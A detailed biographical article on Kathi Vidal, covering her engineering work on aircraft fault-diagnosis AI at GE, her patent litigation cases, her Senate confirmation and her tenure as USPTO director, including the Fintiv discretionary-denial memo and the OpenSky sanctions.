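# Kathi Vidal: engineer, patent litigator and director of the US Patent and Trademark Office

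## Engineering at General Electric and training in patent law

Kathi Vidal is an American electrical engineer and patent litigator who directed the United States Patent and Trademark Office from April 2022 to December 2024. She began her career at General Electric, designing control systems for military aircraft, then practised patent law for about 25 years, first at Fish & Richardson and later at Winston & Strawn. After leaving office she returned to Winston & Strawn, which is now Winston Taylor.

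### How patents work and where companies fight over them

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, usually for 20 years from the application date. In return, the applicant must publish a description full enough for a skilled person to build it. The claims, numbered sentences at the end of the document, set the patent's legal boundary. Each claim lists the features a product or method must have to infringe. A claim with fewer features covers more competing products but is easier to invalidate, because an older machine is more likely to have had all of them. Much of the strategy in patent litigation concerns this trade-off.

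Examiners at the USPTO check that an invention is new, that it would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field, and that it is adequately described. They also check that it is the kind of thing that can be patented at all. Lawyers call this requirement eligibility, or section 101, after its place in the statute, and the courts have read it to exclude abstract ideas, laws of nature and natural phenomena. Vidal later argued an eligibility case for the software company SAP over a patent that a firm named InvestPic held on a statistical analysis of investment data. In 2018 the Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all US patent appeals, held the claims ineligible, however new or clever the mathematics, because their subject was "nothing but a series of mathematical calculations based on selected information" (opinion quoted in IPWatchdog's *Kathi Vidal Has Been Nominated to Head USPTO*,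 2021).

Inventorship is a separate matter. A patent must name the people who conceived the invention, meaning those who formed a definite and complete idea of it in their own minds. A technician who builds the prototype to someone else's instructions is not an inventor, and neither is the employer who paid for the work, although the employer usually ends up owning the patent. Naming the wrong people can invalidate a patent if the owner does not correct the mistake. (As director, Vidal had to say how this rule applies when a person invents something with the help of AI.)

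The president appoints the USPTO's director, subject to Senate confirmation. The director is also Under Secretary of Commerce for Intellectual Property and advises the president, through the Secretary of Commerce, on patents, trademarks and copyright. According to *Vidal, Kathi*, a biography on the American Intellectual Property Law Association's website, the agency had more than 13,000 employees and an annual budget of over $4 billion under Vidal. The director does not examine applications and exercises power mostly through guidance, which binds examiners but not courts.

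Once the USPTO has granted a patent, the owner can sue an infringer in federal district court, where a jury may award damages and a judge may order the infringer to stop. The accused company usually argues that its product falls outside the claims, that the patent is invalid, or both. Invalidity is hard to prove in court because judges and juries must presume that a granted patent is valid unless the challenger presents clear and convincing evidence that it is not.

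If the product comes from abroad, the patent owner can also go to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency. The commission cannot award damages, but it can issue an exclusion order, which requires customs officers to keep the infringing goods out of the country. For a company that manufactures everything in Asia and sells it in the United States, an exclusion order can be worse than paying damages.

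A company accused of infringement can also challenge the patent at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB), a body of judges inside the USPTO. The board hears appeals from applicants whom an examiner has turned down and decides challenges to patents that the office has already granted. The most common challenge is inter partes review (IPR), which Congress created in 2011. The challenger files a petition arguing, from earlier patents and printed publications, that the claims were old or obvious, but cannot argue that the subject matter is ineligible for a patent. If the USPTO opens a review, three judges normally rule within a year, without a jury, and the challenger need only show that invalidity is more likely than not. By statute, the director decides whether to open a review, though in Vidal's years the board's judges usually did so on the director's behalf. Because the standard of proof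 is lower than in court, companies facing a lawsuit often file a petition as well, so the same patent is challenged in two places. Appeals from the district courts, the commission and the board all go to the Federal Circuit.

### College at 16 and the job at GE

Vidal had run out of high-school science and mathematics courses by 15, she said in Binghamton University's *Kathi Vidal is protecting America’s best ideas*, and at 16 she enrolled at Binghamton, a state university in New York near her parents' home. The university did not then admit freshmen to a four-year engineering degree, so she chose mathematical physics because it was the hardest subject offered, then transferred to electrical engineering after taking preparatory courses elsewhere. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees*, completed for her confirmation, Vidal dated her bachelor's degree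 to about June 1990 and a master's from Syracuse University to about June 1992. She also listed a regional win in a student design contest of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, around 1990.

Vidal was working for GE before she graduated, according to the official biography in the records of the U.S. Congress (2023), and took her Syracuse master's through a night programme. GE had also picked her for its Edison Engineering Program, which trained young engineers the company expected to promote. Participants moved to a new business unit every six months. In the evenings, Vidal recalled in the Binghamton interview, they worked in teams on a technical or business problem that GE regarded as unsolvable, and they had to submit a report on it every week. A photograph accompanying O'Brien's *Q&A with Kathi Vidal*, an interview for the Association for Women in Science, shows a class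 in which Vidal was one of two women engineers.

The official biographies describe Vidal's work only as "aircraft and engine-control systems" still in military use. The show notes of a 2019 podcast, Heels of Justice, list the Apache helicopter, gun aiming on the F-16 and F-18 fighters, and the C-17 transport, for which she designed control-stick circuitry that was still in service in 2019. In an aircraft like the C-17, the stick has no simple mechanical link to the wing and tail surfaces. Sensors turn the pilot's hand movement into electrical signals, computers calculate how the surfaces should move, and actuators move them. An error in the stick circuit would therefore directly affect how the aircraft flies. These descriptions of her work all rest on Vidal's own account, but they are consistent with the aircraft controls made at GE's plant in the Binghamton area.

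The Senate questionnaire lists the job as a single entry, "Engineer (Started as Student Intern)", at Lockheed Martin in Johnson City, New York, from May 1984 to December 2002. The end date cannot be right. The same form shows that by then Vidal had finished law school, clerked for a judge and spent five years at a law firm in California. Lockheed Martin had also sold the Johnson City business to BAE Systems in 2000. The start date is possible but odd, because it would make Vidal an intern at 15 or 16, a year before she entered college. A teaching post elsewhere on the form also ends in December 2002, so the job's end date may be a copying error.

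GE sold its aerospace business to Martin Marietta in April 1993, and Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in March 1995 to form Lockheed Martin, which is why Vidal's one job in one town is listed under three names. Vidal noted on the form that her employer was GE Aerospace and then Martin Marietta, and she started law school in 1993. If both are correct, she left in the middle of 1993, after a few months under Martin Marietta, and probably never worked as an engineer for Lockheed Martin. Both IPWatchdog and Binghamton University say the job lasted five years. That would mean she started in 1988, while still an undergraduate, which agrees with the congressional biography, so five years is the figure to use.

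### The AI system for aircraft

The most common claim about Vidal's engineering work is that she designed "one of the first artificial intelligence systems for aircraft". It appears in her congressional biography and in the USPTO press release welcoming her as director. Older versions are narrower. *Kindness*, a 2019 profile by Monica Phillips, has "one of the first leading-edge expert systems", with "artificial intelligence" in brackets. The 2021 White House announcement, which IPWatchdog quoted, is the most informative. It describes a system that used neural networks, fuzzy logic and expert systems to diagnose faults in aircraft.

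These are three different ways of getting from symptoms to a cause. An expert system uses rules that programmers have collected from experienced troubleshooters, such as "if this reading is abnormal and that one is normal, suspect this part". Fuzzy logic lets such rules work with matters of degree, so hydraulic pressure can be "low" to an extent of 0.7 and the conclusion is weighted to match. A neural network is a set of simple numerical units whose connections a training procedure adjusts until known patterns of sensor readings produce the right fault label, so it needs recorded failures to learn from instead of written rules. An engineer might use a network to notice that something is wrong and rules to trace the cause, but how Vidal combined the methods is not public. Her master's thesis was about the system, according to Winston & Strawn's *Kathi Vidal* (2025), and she told O'Brien that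 the subject was sensitive for national security. She settled for a master's because that thesis could stay confidential, while a doctoral dissertation would have had to be published.

Other work on the same problem is public, however, including some done at GE. In October 1983 an Air Force engineer, John Davison, told a military workshop about a contract under which GE was developing an expert system to diagnose faults in digital flight controls. Davison explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance* (1984) that GE was building on DELTA, its system for repairing diesel-electric locomotives, which had taken a year to reach 50 rules and about three years to reach 500. The aircraft version was to start with 50 rules for the F-18 and grow to 1,200.

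Davison also described an example session in which the aircraft has recorded a fault in pitch, the nose-up and nose-down movement. The computer goes directly to its rules for pitch and asks the mechanic whether anyone has checked a particular position sensor in the actuator. If the mechanic answers no, it asks whether he knows where the sensor is. If he doesn't, it shows the parts drawing, marks the spot and explains the test. The Air Force wanted this because, as Davison put it, a mechanic opening the panel of such a system was "like a hog looking at a wristwatch".

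A diagnostic system of this kind was flying by the end of the decade. *Flight demonstration of a self repairing flight control system* (Urnes, Stewart and Eslinger, 1990) describes an expert system on board a NASA F-15 that used sensor readings and the aircraft's built-in tests to identify failed parts during flight. Some faults appear only in hard manoeuvres and disappear on the ground, where crews could spend up to 60 percent of their time trying to reproduce them, according to NASA's *F-15 Flight Research Facility* (2000). NASA dates the flights to late 1989 and early 1990 and lists GE's Aircraft Control Systems Division in Binghamton among the participants. The company, town and years all match Vidal's time at GE, but neither account mentions her, and nothing else on the public record ties her to the project.

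Researchers in the field were also already studying neural networks. A publicly available master's thesis, *Application of Neural Networks to the F/A-18 Engine Condition Monitoring System* (Gengo, 1989), tried them on engine data after compressor blades had failed in flight. *Intelligent systems in aerospace* (Ali, 1990) is a 20-page survey of research on expert systems, neural networks and robotics, including work on fault diagnosis.

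"One of the first" is true only in a generous sense. GE had its contract for a rule-based system before the earliest date Vidal has given for her employment there, and research on the subject had already been published by the time she took her master's. Combining all three techniques in one diagnostic system could have been unusual around 1990, and the White House wording would support that reading, but no independent source confirms it. There is little reason to doubt that she did real AI work at the time, decades before it was a selling point for a patent lawyer.

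### Law school and a year at the Federal Circuit

Vidal has given two reasons for leaving engineering. She told Binghamton University that participants in a GE training exercise asked themselves what they really enjoyed, and her answer was the steep part of the learning curve, before a subject becomes familiar. She told O'Brien that a patent lawyer gets to work across many technologies and a practising engineer does not. The change took some adjustment, partly because, as Heels of Justice noted, a law student has to memorise a great deal and cannot derive the answers.

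Vidal entered the University of Pennsylvania's law school in 1993 and earned her J.D. in May 1996. She did not at first plan to practise patent law. In a 2019 podcast that IPWatchdog wrote up, she said she had thought of returning to GE as a company lawyer. Her 1995 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* dealt with the defence that a plaintiff had knowingly accepted a risk, in suits over the sexual transmission of AIDS. She became editor-in-chief of the student-run review, a post that judges look for when they hire clerks.

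From August 1996 to August 1997, Vidal clerked for Judge Alvin Schall of the Federal Circuit. A clerk at an appeals court usually assists a judge for a year, reading both sides' briefs and the trial record, writing the judge a memorandum before oral argument, and helping to draft the opinion afterwards. The job is useful to a future litigator because it shows which arguments judges accept. Federal Circuit clerks also see patent cases from across the country, along with other cases such as government contract disputes and veterans' claims.

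During Vidal's clerkship, the Federal Circuit had to work out the consequences of two Supreme Court rulings. The first, in April 1996, held that judges, not juries, decide what the words of a patent claim mean. The second, in March 1997, restated when a product that falls just outside those words can still infringe. Vidal remembered the Federal Circuit as collegial, with all the judges in one building and often talking in chambers, and said the clerkship settled her interest in patent law. She joined Fish & Richardson's Silicon Valley office as an associate in October 1997. She could read circuit diagrams and had seen appeals from the judge's side, and she was soon helping to choose which patents a client should assert.

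## Patent litigation, 1997 to 2022

Vidal stayed at Fish & Richardson, an intellectual property firm, for almost 20 years, until April 2017. By the time she left, she ran its litigation group, which had 270 lawyers in 11 offices and made up about 60 percent of the firm. She then moved to Winston & Strawn, a general business firm, as managing partner of its Silicon Valley office and a member of its executive committee.

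Vidal told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2021 that litigation made up about 98 percent of her practice. Early in her career she also did some patent prosecution, drafting applications and arguing with examiners. By her count, she had taken about 32 matters to a decision, 13 percent of them before juries, or about four jury trials in 24 years. In one of those four, she only helped a team with appeal issues and strategy. The 32 matters include inter partes reviews, which the Patent Trial and Appeal Board decides largely on a written record, so she had fewer trials in the ordinary sense than the total suggests. Few patent litigators see many juries, since most patent suits settle.

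Vidal represented both patent owners and companies accused of infringement. She defended Hewlett-Packard, PayPal, Airbnb and VMware, and this work later contributed to a dispute over her ties to large technology companies. The patent owners she represented were all operating companies suing competitors, not firms that earn money only from patents. At the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, her firm filed several petitions for inter partes review (IPR) on behalf of VMware against patents that Intellectual Ventures had asserted, and she defended patents for Cambria, a maker of quartz countertops. In 2017 she filed a Supreme Court brief in *Oil States* for HP, Arm and four other companies, defending IPR against a claim that only a court may cancel a patent. The Court upheld IPR the next year.

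### Power Integrations v. Motorola

Vidal had her first big trial as an associate. The chip designer Power Integrations sued Motorola in Delaware over two patents on chips that convert mains electricity into the low-voltage direct current that phones and other electronics need. Frank Scherkenbach, a senior colleague at Fish & Richardson, was among the lead lawyers. Vidal examined a witness at trial, which many associates never get to do.

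The jury found willful infringement and awarded $32.3 million, then the largest patent verdict in Delaware, according to a Fish & Richardson press release published by LawFuel as *Fish & Richardson Wins $34 Million for Power Integrations in Patent Infringement* (2006). The award was nearly half of Power Integrations' 1998 revenue, but Motorola may never have paid it. Power Integrations wrote in its annual report for 2000 that the patent suit it had filed was settled in 1999. The passage does not name Motorola, but the dates fit. The company's licences, interest and other income together brought in only a few million dollars a year in 1999 and 2000, so any cash payment in those years was probably far below the verdict.

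### SAP v. InvestPic and the two-step test

Other patent lawyers know Vidal best for the SAP case. It began in 2016, when SAP asked a federal court in Texas to invalidate a patent owned by InvestPic, a non-practicing entity. Vidal was SAP's co-lead counsel in the trial court and then argued the appeal.

InvestPic's patent addressed a real weakness in financial software. Many programs assumed that investment returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, but markets produce extreme days far more often than a bell curve predicts. The patent proposed resampling historical data instead. In one version, the bootstrap, a computer repeatedly draws a past return at random, records it and puts it back in the pool. The recorded returns form a distribution based on actual market behavior, including crashes. The claims added a "bias parameter" to control how random the draws are, and some ended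 with a plot of the result.

SAP argued that the subject matter was ineligible for a patent, so it did not need to show that any of this was old. Courts decide eligibility with a test that the Supreme Court set out in 2012 and applied to software in *Alice* in 2014. The judge first asks what the claims are "directed to", meaning where the claimed advance lies. If that is not one of the excluded categories, the patent passes. If it is, the judge then asks whether the remaining elements, alone or in combination, add an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application of it.

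InvestPic lost at both steps. In *SAP America, Inc. v. InvestPic, LLC*, Judge Taranto (2018) wrote for the Federal Circuit that selecting and displaying information is as abstract as the mathematics in between, and that limiting the method to investments did not change this. He contrasted the claims with two earlier patents that had survived. One used rules to produce better lip movements in animated characters, and the other used mathematics to improve a physical system for tracking motion. At the second step, InvestPic's lawyer pointed to the parallel processors that one claim required, but the patent described them as ordinary equipment. Taranto concluded that someone who makes a purely mathematical advance has to look outside patent law for protection, for instance by keeping it secret.

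SAP benefited from the speed of the win as well as the win itself. Other large companies had been trying to invalidate the patent since 2010, according to Winston & Strawn's *Winston Solidifies Concrete Win in Patent Fight over Abstract Idea* (2018). In 2016 the Federal Circuit had undone part of an effort to cancel the patent's claims based on earlier publications. SAP won on the pleadings in May 2017, before any trial and without competing expert witnesses.

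Some patent lawyers thought the court had gone further than necessary. The law firm Fenwick argued in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* that a comparison with earlier cases would have been enough to reach the same result. InvestPic told the Supreme Court that the judges had invented a "physical realm" test and dropped the older question of whether a patent would stop everyone else from using an idea. SAP, in an opposition brief that Vidal filed, denied that any such test existed. InvestPic overstated the ruling a little, since Taranto also accepted that improvements in how computers and networks work can be eligible for patents. But the ruling left little room to patent a new statistical method run on ordinary computers.

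SAP also won $680,000 in attorney's fees, which the Federal Circuit upheld. In American litigation each side normally pays its own lawyers, but a judge can make the loser of an exceptional patent case pay the winner's. InvestPic said it had no assets, so Vidal's team went after the people behind the company, its investors and its own lawyers. In April 2021 the trial judge let SAP reopen the case to try to prove that they should pay. Winston & Strawn presents this ruling as a precedent, though it did not order them to pay. The approach mattered to companies sued by non-practicing entities, because an owner can put a patent in a shell company and leave a winning defendant with nothing to collect.

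### Chamberlain v. Techtronic

A year after the SAP ruling, Vidal's client Chamberlain lost a patent under the same test. Chamberlain, long the dominant American maker of garage door openers, had sued Techtronic in 2016 after the Hong Kong company launched a rival opener under its Ryobi brand. Vidal was lead trial counsel and kept the case when she changed firms, so Fish & Richardson and Winston & Strawn tried it together.

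Chamberlain asserted two patents. The '275 patent covered an opener that wirelessly reports its status, such as whether the door is moving or has met an obstacle. The '966 patent concerned using a power-tool battery as a backup supply. Fish & Richardson and Winston presented the case over eight days, and on August 30, 2017, the jury took less than two hours to find that Techtronic had willfully infringed both patents (Fish & Richardson, 2017). The award was about $3.8 million.

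In May 2018 Judge Harry Leinenweber tripled the damages to $11.4 million, as the law allows for egregious infringement. Techtronic's engineers had taken apart a Chamberlain opener visibly marked with the '275 patent number and used its parts in a demonstration for Home Depot. Earlier in the suit, Leinenweber had announced a preliminary injunction five days before formally entering it, and Techtronic sold Home Depot about 6,000 openers in the interim. In *The Chamberlain Group, Inc. v. Techtronic Industries Co., Ltd*, Leinenweber wrote, "This case was not close." He also awarded attorney's fees and barred Techtronic from selling the infringing openers until the '275 patent expired. The total award was nearly $20 million, according to Hu (2019) in *Fed. Circ. Says Alice Dooms Part Of $20M Garage Door Award*.

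The Federal Circuit overturned much of this in August 2019, when *Chamberlain Grp., Inc. v. Techtronic Indus. Co* (2019) held the '275 claims ineligible. Leinenweber had considered them directed to a particular improvement in a physical machine. The appeal judges, two of whom had also decided SAP, found that the claimed opener differed from its predecessors only in sending its status by radio instead of wire. The patent described wireless transmitters as well understood. At step two, Judge Raymond Chen wrote that wireless communication could not supply the inventive concept "because it is the abstract idea", a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Nixes Claims for Garage Door Opener as Abstract Under Alice* (2019).

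The court upheld the verdict on the battery patent. It vacated the tripled damages, the fees and the injunction, which had rested on the '275 patent alone, and told the trial court to reconsider the monetary awards for the battery patent only. Vidal was on the appeal team but did not argue the case. Her petition to the Supreme Court failed in October 2020.

Chamberlain's case at the International Trade Commission ended worse. It involved a third patent, which covered an opener with a motion detector, and Vidal again led the trial team. The commission issued an exclusion order against Techtronic's openers and told the company to stop selling them. The Federal Circuit reversed in December 2019 because the commission had misread the term "wall console", according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries Week Ending December 13, 2019* (2019). AIPLA's *Fed. Cir. Reverses ITC in Garage Door Opener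 Dispute* (2019) reported the judges' reasoning that the whole invention was putting the detector in the wall unit, so the patent did not cover openers whose wall units lacked one.

Vidal accurately told the Senate Judiciary Committee that one patent had survived in court and that the trade orders had not. But she described the court injunction and tripled damages at length without adding that the Federal Circuit had vacated both. In 2025, Winston & Strawn still advertised the "complete jury trial victory" and the injunction without mentioning the appeal. Techtronic's lawyers, White, Abernathy and colleagues (2020), also exaggerated when they told the Supreme Court in *Brief in Opposition* that all of Chamberlain's suits had ended in Techtronic's favour, which ignores the battery patent.

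Vidal added that Techtronic had since left the market. If so, Chamberlain got the commercial result it wanted, though it is unclear how much the litigation contributed. Techtronic's own damages expert said the company had made no profit on the opener by July 2017.

### Eligibility as a defence and a weakness

SAP was one of several clients for whom Vidal defeated a patent by challenging its eligibility. Airbnb defeated a patent suit that way, and so did the security company Proofpoint, in a case over a patent on detecting phishing emails that impersonate a bank or other trusted party. Polycom, which makes conferencing equipment, defeated one of the patents asserted against it, the one the plaintiff had told the court was more valuable. Hewlett-Packard settled a suit on good terms after filing an eligibility motion and hearing the judge's view of it. Vidal chose these cases herself for the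 Senate, so they can't be used to estimate her success rate, but they show that she used this defence repeatedly. Its obvious advantage is that a judge can rule on it before the expensive part of a case begins.

The Chamberlain opinion shows the same rule working against her. White and colleagues argued that Chamberlain had brought this on itself. To win at trial, it had told the jury that the patent covered every acceptable way of making a garage door opener that reports to a smartphone. It had earlier told the PTAB that the claims were narrower in order to avoid an IPR, and the board had refused to open one on that basis. On appeal, Chamberlain had to defend a broad infringement verdict, so it could not easily present the invention as small and specific. Chamberlain Group (2020) replied that there was no contradiction, because rivals could still send wireless updates in other ways. That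 is hard to reconcile with its own damages expert's testimony that no acceptable alternative existed. The Federal Circuit did not rely on the inconsistency, however, and its reasoning would probably have invalidated the claims under a narrower reading too, as long as their only advance was wireless communication.

On May 15, 2019, Vidal filed the brief asking the Supreme Court to let the SAP ruling stand. On May 15, 2020, she filed Chamberlain's petition, and Chamberlain later argued in its reply that the Federal Circuit had set the bar for eligibility too high. Vidal was representing clients, so neither brief is evidence of what she herself thought the law should be. But the two cases gave her first-hand knowledge of how the rule affects each side, some years before she had to issue guidance on how examiners should apply it to AI.

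### Court time for junior lawyers

An associate can spend years on patent cases without speaking in court, because trials are rare, the sums at stake are large, and clients want the senior partner to argue. Vidal founded Next Gen Lawyers to change this, working with the Federal Circuit Bar Association and ChIPs, a network for women in technology, law and policy.

Vidal's effort to get junior lawyers arguing in court was aimed at judges as much as at law firms. Some judges issue "next gen" orders that encourage parties to give a junior lawyer part of the argument, for example by agreeing to hear a motion orally if a junior will present it. A partner can offer that hearing as a benefit to a client who is nervous about using a junior. Winston & Strawn says Vidal advised district judges and the PTAB on such orders. The board's own programme, LEAP, gives a side extra argument time if a less experienced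 lawyer speaks, and Vidal spoke at its first anniversary event in May 2021. How many juniors got to argue because of her work is unknown. She followed the advice in at least one of her own cases, the Proofpoint suit, where she was lead counsel and an associate named William Logan argued the eligibility motion and won.

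## Confirmation and the running of the patent office, 2021 to 2024

The White House first contacted Vidal about the job on July 28, 2021, and President Biden announced the nomination on October 26. The USPTO had been without a confirmed director since January, when Andrei Iancu, President Trump's appointee, left. Drew Hirshfeld, the commissioner for patents, was running the agency. In Managing IP's *Kathi Vidal confirmed as USPTO director; will focus on pro-bono*, one company's head of patent policy said that even under a director you disagreed with, you would at least know where the office was going.

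The Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Vidal on December 1, 2021, and voted 17–5 in her favour on January 13, 2022. Seven Republicans voted for her, and one Democrat, Jon Ossoff, voted against her (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2022). The full Senate confirmed her by voice vote on April 5, without debate, according to the Congressional Record's *Executive Calendar* (2022). Kimberly Moore, chief judge of the Federal Circuit, swore her in on April 13.

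### What Vidal told the senators

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana led the opposition. According to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Committee Sends Vidal and Stark Nominations to Senate Floor* (2022), he complained that large technology companies dislike patents because they threaten the companies' market dominance, and that the government kept choosing patent office directors from their circle. One of Vidal's predecessors had come from IBM and another from Google. Kennedy did not accuse anyone of misconduct, but he thought the system looked unfair and called Vidal's written answers "evasive".

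In *Questions for the Record*, Vidal told Senator Josh Hawley that she had never represented Facebook, Twitter, Apple, Google or Amazon while at Winston & Strawn. Hawley had asked only about that firm, where she had spent less than five of her 24 years in practice, so her answer did not cover most of her career. She later said that she had "represented big tech". She described her smaller clients to Senator Marsha Blackburn, including a basketball coach and a former professional player who had invented bedsheets made of athletic fabric. She also promised to stay out of any matter involving specific parties while she had a conflict. That would keep her away from a former client's case but would not address Kennedy's concern, which was about general policy.

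Kennedy had a point about the answers. When Senator John Cornyn asked whether it was appropriate for the PTAB to turn away challenges that defendants had filed on time, Vidal replied that she would consider the 822 public comments the USPTO had received. She was franker about patent eligibility, agreeing that the case law was neither clear nor consistent. But she endorsed only "the principle" of Iancu's guidance to examiners, as Inventors Digest's *Pending new USPTO director writes that she backs the notion* pointed out.

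Her most important answer was to Thom Tillis, the senior Republican on the intellectual property subcommittee. Tillis wanted her to keep Iancu's changes at the PTAB, which had made it harder to challenge patents there. He wrote that he would oppose her and hold up the nomination unless she gave an unequivocal yes. Vidal wrote "Yes", but also promised to consider feedback and assess whether more reform was needed. RPX's *Vidal Details Views on Key Patent Issues in Written Responses* (2021) fairly called this a qualified yes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Nominee Gets Backing of Republican Sen. Tillis* (2022), Tillis treated it as a commitment and became the first Republican on the committee to support her.

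Vidal also gave the committee three priorities, none with a numerical target or a deadline. She would reform the office to strengthen patents and clean up the trademark register. She would work with the US Trade Representative and the World Intellectual Property Organization to press other countries to protect American intellectual property. And she would widen the range of people who invent and seek patents.

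### Discretionary denials and the June 2022 memo

The rule that Tillis most wanted to keep came from *Apple v. Fintiv*, a 2020 PTAB decision about patents being challenged in court and at the board at the same time. A company has a year after it is sued to file an IPR petition. The board then takes about six months to decide whether to open a review and normally another year to rule, so a fast court can hold a trial well before the board finishes. For example, a company that is sued in January 2020 and files that December can expect a ruling around June 2022, but a judge who schedules trials within 18 months would start the trial by July 2021.

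Under *Fintiv*, the board could refuse to open the review in such a case, however good the challenge was. Lawyers call this a discretionary denial. The judges weighed six factors:

- whether the court was likely to pause its own case
- how close the trial date was to the board's deadline
- how much work the court and the parties had already done
- how far the arguments overlapped
- whether the parties were the same
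- anything else, including the strength of the challenge

Patent owners liked the rule because it spared them from defending a patent twice. Defendants objected that it rewarded owners for suing in courts with early trial dates, notably the Western District of Texas, and that those dates often slipped, as RPX's *USPTO Director Nominee Kathi Vidal Clears Judiciary Committee* (2022) explained. Tillis shared the objection about dates, and Vidal had promised him a study of it.

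On June 21, 2022, ten weeks after taking office, Vidal changed the rule in *Interim Procedure for Discretionary Denials in AIA Post-Grant Proceedings* (Vidal, 2022). She told the board's judges not to use *Fintiv* against a petition with "compelling" evidence, meaning evidence that, if unrebutted, would plainly lead to the conclusion that at least one claim was unpatentable. This is a higher standard than the reasonable likelihood of success ordinarily required to open a review. She also ended *Fintiv* denials based on a parallel case at the International Trade Commission, since the commission cannot cancel a patent. For cases in court, she told the judges to consider how long cases in the parallel court usually took, and not to let an early trial date outweigh everything else.

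The remaining change, which probably mattered most, let a defendant rule out a *Fintiv* denial by promising not to use in court any argument that it raised, or reasonably could have raised, in its petition. This removed the overlap that *Fintiv* was supposed to prevent, but the defendant gave up arguments that, by statute, it would lose in court only after the board issued a final decision. Cornyn had complained before Vidal's confirmation that a defendant who made the promise could face an infringement trial without its best evidence of earlier inventions. Vidal answered that a party may always give up a right voluntarily.

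It was debatable whether Vidal had broken her word to Tillis. The change on trial dates was close to what he had asked for, and Vidal wrote, citing three recent decisions, that the "compelling" test only confirmed what the board's judges were already doing. But the memo as a whole made *Fintiv* much easier to avoid, and Tillis had told her that he strongly supported *Fintiv*. ACT, a trade group for app developers whose sponsors include Apple, welcomed the memo, saying it protected small companies from expensive suits.

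### Director review and OpenSky

Vidal could also personally re-decide the PTAB's rulings, a power that most of her predecessors had lacked. In June 2021 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthrex* that the board's judges had too much authority for officials appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, because nobody higher in the executive branch could change their decisions. The Court left the board in place and gave the director the power to review any of its decisions, without requiring review of every one. Vidal inherited an interim review procedure that Hirshfeld had set up.

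Her best-known use of the power grew out of a patent verdict against Intel. In March 2021 a Texas jury awarded $2.2 billion to VLSI Technology, a company controlled by the hedge fund Fortress, for Intel's infringement of two semiconductor patents. In 2020 the board had refused Intel's petitions against VLSI's patents because the trials were approaching. After the verdict, two newly formed companies, OpenSky Industries and Patent Quality Assurance, filed their own petitions, saying they were protecting the integrity of the patent system. The board opened both reviews, and Intel joined them.

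VLSI then disclosed that OpenSky had offered to sabotage its own case for payment. OpenSky had also asked Intel for money and discussed a sale of the company to Intel, according to RPX's *Vidal Reinstates Sanctioned PTAB Petitioners in VLSI IPRs*. Vidal took up the case and ordered the parties to produce documents, which OpenSky largely failed to do. In October 2022 she found that OpenSky had abused the process, barred it from active participation and put Intel in charge of the challenge (USPTO's *Director Vidal issues a precedential Director review decision* (2022)).

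Vidal still had to decide whether to let the review continue. Closing it would leave VLSI with a patent that might be invalid, but continuing it would mean that OpenSky's scheme had achieved what Intel could not achieve alone. She asked the board whether the petition had been compelling on the evidence available before the review opened. The board found that it had, and in December Vidal agreed and let Intel continue. Her decision was consistent with her statement to Cornyn that enforcing invalid patents serves no public interest. In May 2023 the board ruled against VLSI, the target of the misconduct, and held the challenged claims unpatentable.

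In December 2022 Vidal dismissed both OpenSky and Patent Quality Assurance from their cases. USPTO's *Director Vidal issues decisions on Director review in two cases involving abuse* (2022) records that she also told VLSI to explain its own misleading statements. Patent Quality Assurance then argued that, as a dismissed party, it was outside her jurisdiction and did not have to answer questions about fees. By early February she had reinstated both companies so that she could penalise them. OpenSky's penalty was $413,264.15 of VLSI's legal fees. In March 2024 she postponed payment until the end of OpenSky's appeals (USPTO, 2024). The sum is about 0.02 percent of the verdict, which makes it a weak deterrent to anyone attempting the same thing in a case of that size.

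Even that penalty may not stand. OpenSky argues that Congress never explicitly authorised the director to award attorney's fees, and that a reasonable petition to a government agency is protected from punishment, two questions listed in Fed Circuit Blog's *OpenSky Industries, LLC v. VLSI Technology LLC*. Vidal maintained that she had punished what OpenSky did after filing, under a regulation that names attorney's fees as a possible sanction. Kass (2026) reported in *Fed. Circ. Doubts Ability To Review Sanctions From VLSI Saga* that a Federal Circuit panel suggested in May 2026 that it might have no jurisdiction over the sanctions. On June 1 OpenSky asked the court to erase the penalty, as Bloomberg Government's *VLSI Patent Challenger’s $413,000 Sanction Scrutinized on Appeal* (2026) reported, and the appeal was still undecided in August.

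### Rules proposed, rules finished and a memo withdrawn

Vidal had called the June 2022 memo interim and said that formal rules would replace it. In April 2023 the USPTO published a long list of ideas for such rules. One would have let the board turn away for-profit challengers, such as OpenSky, that nobody had accused of infringement and that had no product in the field. Supporters of IPR objected that the statute lets anyone except the patent's owner file a petition. The notice drew more than 14,000 comments. A year later the agency proposed a much smaller set, mainly about repeated petitions against one patent and how parties should argue over discretionary denial, but had not finished them when Vidal left.

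Vidal completed the rules for Director review in October 2024. A separate regulation in June 2024 restricted how the director and other managers could influence a panel before it decided a case. Senator Patrick Leahy had asked about such influence during her confirmation because he was concerned that directors were secretly steering the judges.

The USPTO (2025) withdrew the memo on February 28, 2025, in a short bulletin that referred lawyers back to *Fintiv* and the board's other precedents. Repealing a regulation would have required public notice and a comment period. Vidal had more than two years to write one on parallel court cases but did not finish it, which is a fair criticism of how she handled the issue, whatever one thinks of the policy.

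Her successors then used Director review to the opposite effect. The USPTO's public list of these decisions has ten entries under parallel proceedings, dated between March and August 2025, in which officials overturned a decision to open a review and refused the petition. Two entries from the same months favoured the challenger.

### The backlog and the examiners

By the spring of 2025 more than 800,000 patent applications were waiting for review, and an application took over two years on average to reach a final outcome. When senators put these figures to John Squires, Trump's nominee to succeed Vidal, he called the backlog "unacceptable", repeating Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's word (Squires, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). Vidal said she had met so many of the administration's goals for 2022 to 2026 that they filled a section of the USPTO's website (Phillips, 2025, *Kathi Vidal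 interview*). Both accounts can be true, because an agency can complete many projects while its main queue gets longer.

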